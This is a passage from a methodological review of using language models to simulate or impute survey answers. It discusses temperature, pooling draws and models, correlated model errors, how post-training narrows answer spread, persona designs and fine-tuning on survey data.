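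The best temperature also depends on the human data used to set it. Engineers often fit temperature to a single correct or majority label for each item, so that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found that fitting to the full distribution of human labels always gave a higher temperature. It was about 1.3 times as high for recognising objects in pictures, where people mostly agree, and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where they often don't. The models were small classifiers, so the exact factors may not apply to chatbots. But there is no reason to expect a temperature chosen for accuracy to reproduce human disagreement, just as filling in missing data with the most accurate guesses doesn't reproduce the data's variance.

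A fitted temperature can carry over to new questions from the same survey. Abels and colleagues left out each of their World Values Survey questions in turn, fitted the temperature on the others, and applied it with their mean correction to the question left out. Across ten countries, the spread of the synthetic answers came much closer to the human spread. The test was favourable because the questions all came from one survey and were answered by the same populations.

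There is less reason to expect a fitted temperature to work on another dataset. None of these studies fitted a temperature on one survey and tested it on a different one, but the best setting often changed with the task. In the operations-management study, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen matched a 72-billion-parameter version at temperature 3 in an experiment on supply contracts, but needed 3.5 or 4 to do so in an auction experiment.

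The earlier table shows how large the resulting error can be. A temperature of 4.4 turns odds of 40 to 1 into the desired 70/30 split. On other questions, the same temperature turns odds of 4 to 1 into a 58/42 split and odds of a million to one into a 96/4 split.

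## Pooling repeated draws and several models

Pooling means collecting many answers, from one model or several, and combining them, whereas temperature changes how the software draws a single answer. Researchers who pool answers hope that errors will cancel in the average and that disagreement among the answers will show how uncertain the average is. In multiple imputation, this disagreement is the between-imputation variance B, which Rubin's rules use to widen the error bar. B captures more or less of the real uncertainty depending on what the researcher changes from one imputation to the next.

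### What B contains

Suppose a country's true mean worry about climate change is 3.0 on the five-point scale. Four kinds of error can push a synthetic estimate away from 3.0. One batch of answers differs from the next by chance. The wording of the prompt shifts all the answers to it. Each model has a slant of its own. Finally, all the models may share an error, perhaps because they learned from much the same text. With invented sizes for the errors, B would pick up the following:

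| What changes between imputations | Errors that B includes | Typical spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw | Chance (0.02) | 0.02 |
| The wording of the prompt as well | Chance and wording (0.08) | 0.08 |
| The model as well | Chance, wording and model (0.10) | 0.13 |

A shared error of 0.2 would not appear in this table, because B measures differences between estimates and the shared error is the same in all of them. Rerunning one prompt gives the smallest B, but the estimate still contains all four errors.

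*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) formalizes the same idea. When the errors of several language models are all equally correlated, each model's error is a common factor plus independent noise. Averaging more models reduces the noise but not the common factor.

### Rerunning one prompt

Reruns of a single prompt often hardly differ. Suchecki and Florès found that the variance between reruns of GPT-5-mini was only 12% of the disagreement among people with similar profiles. In a more extreme case, from *Prompts to Proxies* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each question from a Pew survey 300 times as "an average adult respondent", at temperature 0.7. The average entropy was 0.016, so close to zero that nearly all 300 answers to a typical question must have been the same. This is partly because the prompt asked for an average person, but it also shows that 300 reruns can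 add very little to a single run.

A small B would be acceptable if it grew whenever the model had less information. Imputation theory requires draws to vary more when there is less information about the missing values. Van Buuren tested GPT-4o-mini against this requirement with 400 factual questions, each about a different passage of text. The model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7 with the full passage, then with only the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, and finally with none.

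The test compared two measures of uncertainty. One is the share of draws that give the most common answer, which researchers often report as the model's confidence. The other is entropy, which also depends on how the remaining draws are spread. If six of ten draws give one answer and the other four agree on a second, the top share is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the other four all differ from one another, the top share is still 0.6 but the entropy rises to 1.77 bits.

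Entropy rose steadily as van Buuren removed more of the passage, and it predicted accuracy slightly better than the top share did. With half the passage left, entropy explained 24.3% of the variance in accuracy and the top share explained 18.6%. The gap looked larger among 148 questions that the model could answer only with the passage. Without the passage, accuracy on these questions fell to 0.05 while the top share was still 0.52. But van Buuren selected them partly for their high entropy without the passage, which favours entropy in the comparison.

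Neither measure helps when the model repeats the same mistake. For 41 of the 400 questions, GPT-4o-mini answered correctly with the passage but gave practically the same wrong answer every time without it. One of these questions asked what "AFC" stands for. Entropy was near zero both for these questions and for the 54 that the model could answer from memory, so no one could tell the two groups apart by looking only at the draws.

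Suchecki and Florès's deletion experiment in effect applied the same test to surveys. GPT-5-mini did badly because its unexplained variance hardly rose when the personas contained less information.

### Half a survey, imputed five times

Holtdirk and colleagues ran the largest test of pooled draws, with more than five million imputed answers from US and German surveys. Each trial began with 500 real people who had answered the same opinion question. The researchers deleted half of the answers, filled them in five times, and pooled the five datasets by Rubin's rules. They then estimated by regression how strongly the opinion was related to political ideology, and checked whether the 95% interval contained the value for the much larger pool the 500 came from.

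Depending on the trial, they deleted the answers completely at random (MCAR), more often for people towards one end of the ideological scale (MAR), or more often for people whose answers were towards one end of the opinion scale (MNAR).

To choose a prompt, Holtdirk and colleagues first compared 84 configurations on ten questions from one Pew survey. The prompts included the profiles and answers of 10 or 100 real respondents as examples. The configurations differed in how the software picked those examples, how the prompt presented them, and whether the model chose one answer option or gave a percentage for each. The best configuration showed the model the respondents most similar to the person with the missing answer and asked for percentages. The software drew the imputed answers from those percentages.

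The main comparison covered 140 questions from 14 other Pew surveys. It included Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. These are the shares of 95% intervals that contained the true value:

| | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no examples | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
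| Multiple imputation by predictive mean matching | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Leaving out everyone with a missing answer | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

A prompt without examples is essentially the persona prompt used for most synthetic samples. Its coverage was between 0.60 and 0.78, even though half the answers in every dataset were real. Those real answers dilute the effect of any errors in the other half, which cannot happen in a fully synthetic sample.

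The 100 examples helped a great deal, but the resulting intervals were still slightly less reliable than those from leaving out the people with missing answers. The language model was more accurate, with a median error between 0.035 and 0.048, compared with 0.040 to 0.062 after leaving people out. Predictive mean matching was about as accurate as the language model, and its wider intervals were more reliable when answers were missing completely at random (MCAR) or missing at random (MAR).

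The language models' coverage also varied more by topic than that of predictive mean matching. Across the 14 Pew surveys, the coverage of predictive mean matching never fell below 0.86. With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b's coverage fell as low as 0.76 and Qwen's as low as 0.50, and the worst results came from surveys about race and about gender and leadership. On the two German election surveys, gpt-oss-120b's coverage was 0.78, while that of predictive mean matching was at least 0.96.

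### Bias, not narrow intervals

The low coverage may well be due to a B that is too small. Predictive mean matching was the only method in the study that redrew the parameters of its imputation model for each dataset, as proper imputation requires. To save computing time, the researchers also drew all five of gpt-oss-120b's imputations for a missing answer from a single set of stated percentages. All five datasets therefore shared any error in those percentages.

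But when Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times for two questions, using Qwen, they traced the low coverage to bias. One question asked how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top business job. With 100 examples and answers missing completely at random, only 19% of the intervals contained the true value. The estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across the repetitions, which calls for intervals about 0.196 wide, and the actual intervals averaged 0.198. But the estimates were too low by an average of 0.141, nearly three times their standard deviation. A bias of that size is enough by itself to reduce coverage to about 20%.

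The published figures also suggest that Qwen's imputations went wrong by reversing the relationship with ideology. Filling in half the answers at random should halve the estimated relationship, and doing so lowered it by 0.085, so the true value is about 0.17. If Qwen's answers had shown no relationship, the real half would have kept the estimate near 0.085, but it fell to about 0.03.

The second question was how often people come across altered or made-up videos and images. The estimates were too low by only about 0.05, and 96% of the intervals contained the true value. The standard deviation was about 0.03, so intervals 0.12 wide would have been enough to cover the random variation. The actual intervals were about 0.21 wide, and the extra width made up for the bias.

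Holtdirk and colleagues chose one question on which the language model did badly and one on which it did well, so these two cases can't show how common each pattern is. Even so, a better estimate of B wouldn't necessarily have helped, because intervals for the ambition question would have to be more than twice as wide as the random variation justified to reach 95% coverage.

### Scores that pick the wrong method

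The same study found that ordinary prediction scores would not have led a researcher to the best imputation method. A method based on decision trees had the highest macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives every answer option equal weight, when answers were MCAR or MAR. But its coverage ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 across the three conditions, well below that of predictive mean matching.

The overall distribution of imputed answers matched that of the true answers better when answers were missing at random (MAR), but failed to match it when they were missing not at random (MNAR). Under MNAR, the remaining answers are a skewed sample, so every method that learns from them reproduces the skew. Prompts without examples avoided this and came closest to the true distribution, but their coverage was among the lowest.

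For Qwen3-30B-A3B, prediction scores were also poor guides to the best prompt. Across 84 configurations, rankings by accuracy or macro-F1 correlated at most 0.32 with rankings by error or coverage. Noise in the trials would have limited even a perfect score to a correlation between 0.58 and 0.69. Accuracy scores did work for a smaller Qwen model, so a researcher can't assume in advance that they will work or that they won't.

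Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about language models, partly because they applied different standards. They used a survey of 946 Florida residents about preparing for Hurricane Milton in 2024. They deleted answers from 189 of the respondents and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill them in. The most elaborate prompt included statistics from the other 757 respondents, the answers of five similar people, and a hint about how vulnerable households tended to differ.

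In the hardest test, the researchers deleted every answer about hurricane preparation from respondents who met at least two of four criteria: low income, minority status, renting and a health problem. This prompt had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 1.44 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.50 for a method based on decision trees and 1.67 for predictive mean matching. The tree method had the lowest RMSE in the three easier tests.

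Best guesses score well on RMSE, and at the study's temperature of 0.1 the model's answers would have been close to best guesses. The comparison therefore can't show which completed dataset would give valid error bars. Wang, Guo and McCarty list the coverage of pooled intervals as a secondary measure, but their main comparison uses RMSE and average bias. One of their preset checks required B to be greater than zero, which even slightly varied draws would satisfy.

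The most useful result from Wang, Guo and McCarty is that errors can cancel out in an average. In one test, a simpler prompt with five randomly chosen respondents as examples had an average bias of 0.000. But its estimates were 0.34 points too high for 47 less vulnerable people and 0.41 points too low for 39 vulnerable people. An estimate of the difference between the two groups would be wrong by 0.75 points, and pooling more draws from the same prompt would not reveal this error. They recommend always reporting bias separately for such groups.

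### Varying the prompt

Changing the prompt's wording between imputations includes a source of error that rerunning the same prompt leaves out. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the size of this error by asking 12 models ten questions from international values surveys under 30 sets of instructions. The instructions combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". They also reran one of the prompts ten times with different random seeds.

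For 42% of the usable combinations of model and question, the standard deviations from rewording and rerunning added up to more than the standard deviation between models. When Nguyen and Ahmad placed the models on a well-known map of the world's cultural values, changing only the tone moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, and another by only 0.1.

Rerunning one prompt isn't enough, because it misses how answers change with the wording. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked how justifiable homosexuality is, its answer to the first wording differed from its answers to 25 of the 29 others. The standard deviation was 1.23 points on a ten-point scale. Nguyen and Ahmad used settings that made Claude's reruns identical, so a researcher who only repeated one prompt would have found a B of zero.

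Rewording a question still can't reveal errors that appear under every wording. On the same question, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models consistently gave the maximum score of 10. Ten of the 12 models answered enough questions to appear on the map, and with neutral wording all ten, including models from Chinese developers, fell in the half representing self-expression values. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that a model's answers can be perfectly stable without having any meaningful connection to human culture.

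Researchers also have no natural rule for how different the wordings should be. In proper imputation, the real answers determine how much the draws vary, but with rewording, the researcher can make B larger or smaller by choosing wordings that differ more or less. Holtdirk and colleagues tested their 84 configurations one at a time. Drawing each imputation from a different one of the better configurations would at least have included variation from the choice of prompt in B.

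When prompts describe different people, the differences between their answers are meant to represent disagreement in the population and should not be counted as uncertainty about an estimate. In *Prompts to Proxies*, ensembles of varied prompts matched the human survey better than 300 repeated answers to one prompt did. Li and colleagues propose a related method called synthetic variation. To estimate men's views on abortion, they asked GPT-4 about men in various subgroups and weighted the answers. On some questions, this gave far more varied results than asking about "a man". The method depends on accurate answers for each subgroup, and with more detailed personas GPT-4 sometimes got the most common answer wrong.

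### How many models count as one

Different models seem to offer more independent opinions than reruns or rewordings do. How much they help depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If M models have errors of equal variance and every pair has a correlation of r, the error of their average has a variance of

(1 + (M − 1)r)/M

times the error variance of one model. With independent errors, this factor would be 1/M. The effective number of independent models is therefore

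M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

As M grows, this approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the correlations between models' errors on 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. At that average, three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones, and infinitely many are equivalent to about 1.3. Averaging three models' forecasts reduces the typical error by about 8% compared with using one model, and adding more models could not reduce it by more than about 12%.

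Some of this correlation arises because all forecasters are scored against the same outcomes. A forecaster's error is the difference between a probability and an outcome of 0 or 1, so two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, however they arrived at that number. The figure of 0.77 therefore overstates how similar the models' own mistakes are. The arithmetic still holds, because averaging can't remove a shared error, whatever its cause.

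The arithmetic also overstates the benefit of pooling, because a correlation ignores each model's average error. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts still leaves an overestimate of 11 points.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated shared and random errors more directly. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 problems that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. For each model and problem, they split the error into the average error over all draws, which repeated sampling can't remove, and how far each draw deviated from that average. For the typical model, the average error accounted for 91% of the total variance.

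Averaging 30 draws from one model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the draws had been unbiased on each problem, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. Draws from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so mixing models was only slightly more useful than repeating one.

The same correlations show how well Rubin's rules would work if a researcher treated each model's estimate as an imputation. With many models, B captures the share of the error variance that differs between them, 1 − r, while the pooled estimate still contains the shared part, r. The intervals are wide enough only if r is 0.5 or less:

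| Whose errors | Correlation r | Three count as | Limit for any number | Coverage of a 95% interval from many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.2 | 2.1 | 5 | over 99% |
| Different models, rough estimates | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 90% |
| Different models, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 72% |
| One model rerun, rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 47% |

The human figure is the midpoint of the 0.1 to 0.3 range that Spiro cites from earlier research. The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero across questions and that the samples are large enough to make U negligible. A bias in the same direction on every question, like the one in Spiro's data, would reduce coverage further.

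### Disagreement that doesn't track error

Fortuna and Bertalanič also varied how much the draws disagreed, and this barely changed the error. When they raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four of the models, the typical disagreement within a team of ten draws more than quadrupled, but the team's error changed by about 1% at most. In another experiment, they showed each team member the others' answers and let it revise its own. After two rounds of revision, disagreement in teams of five had fallen by 93%, but the error the draws shared was practically unchanged. A researcher who used disagreement as the error bar would have reported very different levels of certainty for nearly the same estimates.

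Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with pooling each model's own draws. But the mixture was not significantly better than the best of the five, and none of the 4,928 mixtures tested significantly beat the most accurate model in the study. Mixing models is therefore most useful when nobody knows which model is best, as is often the case in survey work, because identifying the best model requires human answers.

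The models had at most 72 billion parameters and could not use extended reasoning, so stronger ones might behave differently. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that better models make more independent errors. The study compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests and a task rating job applicants. On one set of four-option tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random.

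That baseline is low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, even to independent test-takers. Comparing error similarity across pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Choosing the strongest model from each of several companies may therefore produce a less varied ensemble than the number of companies suggests.

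However, agreement alone is a poor measure of shared error. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified software, and their answers agreed so often that the study counted them as about 1.6 independent evaluations. The calculation compares the variance in the number of yes votes with the variance independent voters would produce. Five perfect models would always agree, so this method would count them as one. To measure what an ensemble loses to shared error, a researcher has to compare the models' answers with the right answers or, in a survey, with people's answers.

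### Ensembles in surveys

The correlations above come from questions with factual answers and may be higher or lower for opinions. Available survey results suggest that models do share important faults. Abels and colleagues tested models from five families and found that the models' answers consistently varied less than people's. In the European data of Suchecki and Florès, both models gave answers that were too trusting when asked whether people mostly try to be helpful, Gemini by half a human standard deviation and GPT-5-mini by a full one. Averaging the two would give an error of three quarters of a standard deviation, which is larger than Gemini's alone.

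Combining models can also make compression harder to see. Suppose one model always answers 2 on the climate question and another always answers 4. A sample with equal numbers from each has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, close to the 1.1 in the earlier example of ten people. The SD ratio would look good, but all the variation would come from the difference between the two models. The sample would contain no answers of 1, 3 or 5, and adding a third model could greatly change the apparent division of opinion.

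Ensembles can be useful for simulating disagreement, as AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators were. But we can't tell from the overall amount of variation whether the models disagree on the same questions as people do.

### What proper draws would need

In proper imputation, B reflects how much the available human answers leave uncertain. A researcher who has some human answers can bring a language model closer to this by refitting it on resampled data:

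1. Draw a new sample of the same size, with replacement, from the people who answered.
2. Use this sample to redo everything that depends on human answers, such as further training of the model, the choice of examples for the prompt, or the temperature.
3. Fill in the missing answers once with the refitted system.
4. Repeat the first three steps for each dataset, then combine the results by Rubin's rules.

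The imputations would then differ more when there are few human answers and less when there are many. If the prompt includes examples, the second step needs no training, because the software can select them from the resampled respondents. Holtdirk and colleagues' chosen configuration instead picked the most similar people from the same fixed group, so every imputation for a given person used the same examples.

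Repeated draws would take longer, though. In their tests, gpt-oss-120b took about 15 minutes to impute one question with 100 examples and one response per missing answer. Five separate rounds would take more than an hour, compared with one to seven seconds for the statistical methods.

The choice of model needs similar treatment, as in Goh and Kim's method, which favours models that fit the real answers better. Giving every available language model the same weight means assuming that all are equally plausible and that the products of a few companies cover the full range of plausible descriptions of the public. The correlated errors make the second assumption doubtful.

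Van Buuren suggests changing how a model draws its answers. If a model were asked for someone's eye colour with no other information, it would draw from a pool of possible people whose eye colours reflect those in the population. Details such as hair colour would narrow the pool. Language models would then work more like predictive mean matching, but this remains a proposal.

None of these methods can make a sample proper without human answers, because there would be nothing to resample and no way to tell which models are more plausible. Refitting can also leave a bias in place. If a model's training outweighs the examples in the prompt, every resampled set of examples will lead to much the same wrong answer, and B will stay small. On the question about ambitious women, Qwen's estimates were far off even with 100 real respondents in each prompt. Reducing such an error requires comparing the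 estimates with people's answers and correcting for the difference.

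## Changing how the model is asked or trained

Raising the temperature and pooling more draws leave the model and the prompt unchanged. Researchers have tried changing the prompt, by asking for percentages instead of a single answer or by writing personas with more individual traits. They have also tried changing the model, by training it on survey answers or training it to forget published statistics. Whether any of these changes can work depends on why the model's answers vary too little.

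### How training narrows the answers

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it on requests paired with good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. Later stages reward replies that people prefer or that a program can check. Early research attributed the loss of variety in models' output to these rewards. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that a model's output is less varied after reinforcement learning from human preferences than after supervised fine-tuning. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) cites this result along with several later studies that agree.

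Newer evidence on survey answers points to supervised fine-tuning instead. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one 70-billion-parameter model through its training. At each stage, the model answered six World Values Survey questions as respondents from 12 countries, and the software always took its most likely answer:

| Training stage | SD ratio | Answers that match the person's own |
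|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1) | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning (Tulu 3) | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After training on preferences | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed half of the spread with almost no gain in accuracy, and the later stages did not restore it. But the base model's 1.22 doesn't mean that it reproduced human disagreement. At temperature zero, all of this spread is between personas. The base model's answers were also further from the matched person's answer, by 1.12 scale points on average compared with 0.93 after fine-tuning, so much of its extra variation probably didn't reflect real differences between respondents. The base model also received a differently formatted prompt, because base models don't take chat instructions.

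*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found a similar pattern on 15 tasks that included mathematics and creative writing. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in a version trained to reason at length and 38% in an ordinary assistant. The likely reason is that the example replies came from only two teacher models and were too alike. A version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept at least 71%. But on school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed another 37% of the base model's diversity from the assistant.

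At the extreme, a model gives practically the same answer every time. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found that GPT-3.5 did this on some psychology questions, as if they had a correct answer. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and chat versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 factual questions, with each version answering every question ten times at temperature 1. The base model's ten answers all agreed on 1% of the questions, and the chat version's all agreed on 28.5%. Agreement on a factual question may only mean that the model knows the answer, so this test can't show how much of the lost variety was worth keeping.

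Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. They estimate that tuning raised a model's score by about 6.5 points through better instruction-following and lowered it by about 1.7 points by narrowing the range of its answers. The comparison is imperfect because they read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the tuned models for percentages.

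### Models with their refusals removed

Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, and it might also make the model cautious about expressing unusual opinions. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested this with "abliteration", which removes the direction in a model's internal activations that is associated with refusing. For each respondent to a Taiwanese survey held after the 2024 elections, they gave three open models five demographic facts, 28 of the person's answers, and the national shares for 14 other questions. The models then predicted the person's answers to those 14 questions.

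| | SD ratio, original model | SD ratio, refusals removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 0.90 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.76 | −0.1 |
| Gemma3 27B | 0.67 | 0.45 | −2.3 |

The spread rose slightly in one of the three models and fell in the other two. It should have risen in all three if refusal training were the main cause of compression. This is evidence against refusal training as a general cause, but other parts of the training could still be responsible. Abliteration leaves in place nearly everything a model learned from example replies and preferences, and Ku and colleagues did not test base models. Their results are therefore compatible with Ziaei's.

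They also trained a random forest, an ordinary statistical method, on about 960 respondents at a time. It was more accurate than any of the language models, but its SD ratio was only 0.72, which they take as a sign that compression comes partly from the task of predicting individuals. That fits imputation theory, since a random forest fills in best guesses. The result shows that language models aren't unusual in compressing answers, but it doesn't explain why their training makes them behave like best-guess methods.

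The SD ratios also differed widely between questions, which the averages don't show. The models' ratios were between 0.32 and 0.46 on whether it would be good to have a strong leader who ignores parliament. But answers from two of the three models varied more than people's did on the question of independence or unification with China.

### Playing a typical person

A prompt that asks for a strong Republican tends to produce a typical strong Republican. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measured this on three US surveys, using personas made from age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the models' answers as in people's. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly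 correlated as people's. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model tested, had the most extreme figures, and its answers within each party had less than half the human standard deviation.

Adding a backstory to a persona can compress variance further. When Özkan added backstories to the Turkish personas, the SD ratio fell to between 0.20 and 0.37, and the match with the human distribution dropped by 10 to 11 points out of 100. This happened whether the model chose an answer or gave percentages. Özkan's explanation is that an instruction to play a character draws the model into role-play.

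But *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, found that personas built from a person's earlier survey answers gave more varied results than purely demographic ones on all four scales. The kind of detail may explain the difference between the two results. Real answers show how a person differs from what is typical of their demographic group, while a story invented to suit the demographics mostly adds typical details.

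### Asking for the whole distribution

A researcher can ask a model once for a verbalized distribution, the percentage of people who would choose each option, instead of asking thousands of personas for one answer each. Bang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meister and colleagues, which found that models describe a group's answers better than they simulate them. Hu and colleagues also found that stated percentages consistently outperformed token probabilities for instruction-tuned models.

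Özkan compared the two approaches in four scenarios. The model played 40 characters based on Turkish survey respondents, each of whom chose an option, and this was repeated five times per scenario. Özkan also asked the model to state the distribution of choices for the whole population, and averaged three attempts. The most popular option got 69% of the characters' choices on average, but 36% in the stated distributions.

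Answers clustered most in scenarios with one sensible answer, but they also clustered on matters of taste such as food preferences, where 96% of the characters chose the same option. This experiment had no human benchmark, so it shows that the same model describes the population in two incompatible ways but doesn't establish that 36% is right.

Özkan used real answers from the World Values Survey as the benchmark and repeated the comparison with three model families. Separate personas gave SD ratios between 0.40 and 0.56, which is at most a third of the human variance. Stated distributions matched the human shares better, by about 7 to 10 points out of 100, but their SD ratios were between 1.26 and 1.37, which is 59% to 88% more variance than the human answers had.

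Sharpening the stated percentages, as lowering the temperature would, is the obvious correction, but it can distort the mean. Suppose a model states 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% for answers 1 to 5, a mean of 2.2. Squaring these shares and rescaling them moves the mean to 1.7, because the extra probability goes to the most common answer. Özkan found that sharpening lowered fidelity by four points. A correction that replaces the stated distribution with the closest narrower one with the same mean brought the SD ratio to 1.11 and improved fidelity by 2.1 points. Like the correction Abels and colleagues use with temperature, it leaves any error in the mean unchanged.

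A verbalized distribution restores the total spread of answers to one question, but it contains no respondents, so it doesn't show who holds which opinion. Özkan adds this information afterwards by giving each character an answer that fits both the stated shares and the character's profile. The method needs only one model call per question, but the differences between groups are only as good as the rule that assigns the answers.

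The stated shares could also be memories of published survey results. Özkan's attempt to rule this out mostly failed:

- Asking about a subgroup predicted that subgroup's answers worse than simply reusing the national distribution did.
- A relevant change to the prompt moved the average answer by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but an irrelevant change moved it by 1.49. Sensitivity to the prompt is therefore no evidence of reasoning about the population.

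Özkan built personas from five of a person's values and used them to predict ten other attitudes. These personas beat purely demographic ones by about three points, so their benefit was not entirely due to memory.

Getting accurate percentages from a model also remains hard. Hu and colleagues scored 45 models on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with people's answers and 0 is no closer than an even split across the options. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Giving a model more time to reason did not improve its score.

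A related method has the model write a sentence or two instead of giving a number. Software then maps this text to a distribution over the rating scale, as Research Live's *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study* explains. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), the study behind the Colgate-Palmolive test, uses this method because asking directly for a rating produces distributions that are too narrow. Some of the resulting spread comes from the mapping, since one text can count partly towards several ratings. A better SD ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the synthetic respondents disagree more.

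### Giving personas hidden traits

A higher temperature makes simulated respondents disagree more but doesn't give them stable opinions. Bang and colleagues measured stability with a survey in which most of the 622 participants answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. About 8% of people's answers crossed the scale's midpoint the second time. With the usual remedies (a higher temperature, instructions to be diverse, or backstories), 15% to 18% of a Qwen model's answers crossed it, so researchers using such a panel would record changes of opinion that hadn't happened.

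Their alternative, latent-predisposition personas, gives each synthetic respondent random but lasting traits:

1. The software draws a level of political engagement: high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%. It also draws the importance of six values, such as tradition and security. For each issue, it then draws a departure from the party line, which the prompt expresses as being "somewhat more liberal" than people with similar politics, for example. Highly engaged personas have no such departures, while those with low engagement have them on about 80% of issues. This follows a long-standing finding that consistent ideology is concentrated among people who follow politics closely.
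2. The model reads the persona, and the software records the probability of each answer.
3. The software sharpens these probabilities, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.15. Each persona now answers consistently.
4. Finally, the software shifts the answers along the scale until the totals within each party match published survey results. This keeps the personas in roughly the same order.

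With hidden traits, two demographically identical personas can disagree about taxes and will still disagree when asked later. The traits restore the disagreement among people who share a description through differences between personas instead of random noise.

To judge the links between opinions, Bang and colleagues measured the gap between the synthetic and human tables of correlations. Noise can shrink this gap by weakening all correlations, so they compared methods at the same stability, 90% of the human level:

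| | A second human sample | Hidden traits | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day survey, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| Federal spending survey, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Ten-day survey, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending survey, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Hidden traits had the smallest error every time, though the advantage in the last row is uncertain. Personas of the same form but with random hobbies and routines had much larger errors on the ten-day survey (2.10 for Qwen), so the gain can't be due to longer prompts.

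It is less clear how much the language model contributes. When Bang and colleagues skipped the new prompts and added the random traits to Qwen's demographic answers as numbers, the error was 1.74, nearly as good as the 1.65 with the prompts. With Gemma, the error without the prompts was 2.46, so the model was essential there. On GPT-6.1-Sol, which can't be sharpened because its probabilities aren't available, the method did worse than an alternative when the researchers calibrated within parties.

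A model can't have memorized the random traits, but the links it makes between such traits and opinions could partly reflect published survey results. The researchers also chose the amount of disagreement themselves, by tuning the settings on half of the ten-day survey. Those settings then worked on the other two surveys, but all three surveys were American and political, and a country with many parties might need different settings.

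The method doesn't correct reactions to new information. In an experiment where news-style messages moved people's opinions by 0.10 standard deviations on average, the same messages moved ordinary Qwen personas by 0.64 and personas with hidden traits by 0.39 to 0.48.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Further training on survey data should teach a model how people answer. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to match whole answer distributions instead of majority answers. Ziaei describes 2025 work in which Kolluri and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies were 26% closer to the human distributions than those of the model they started from.

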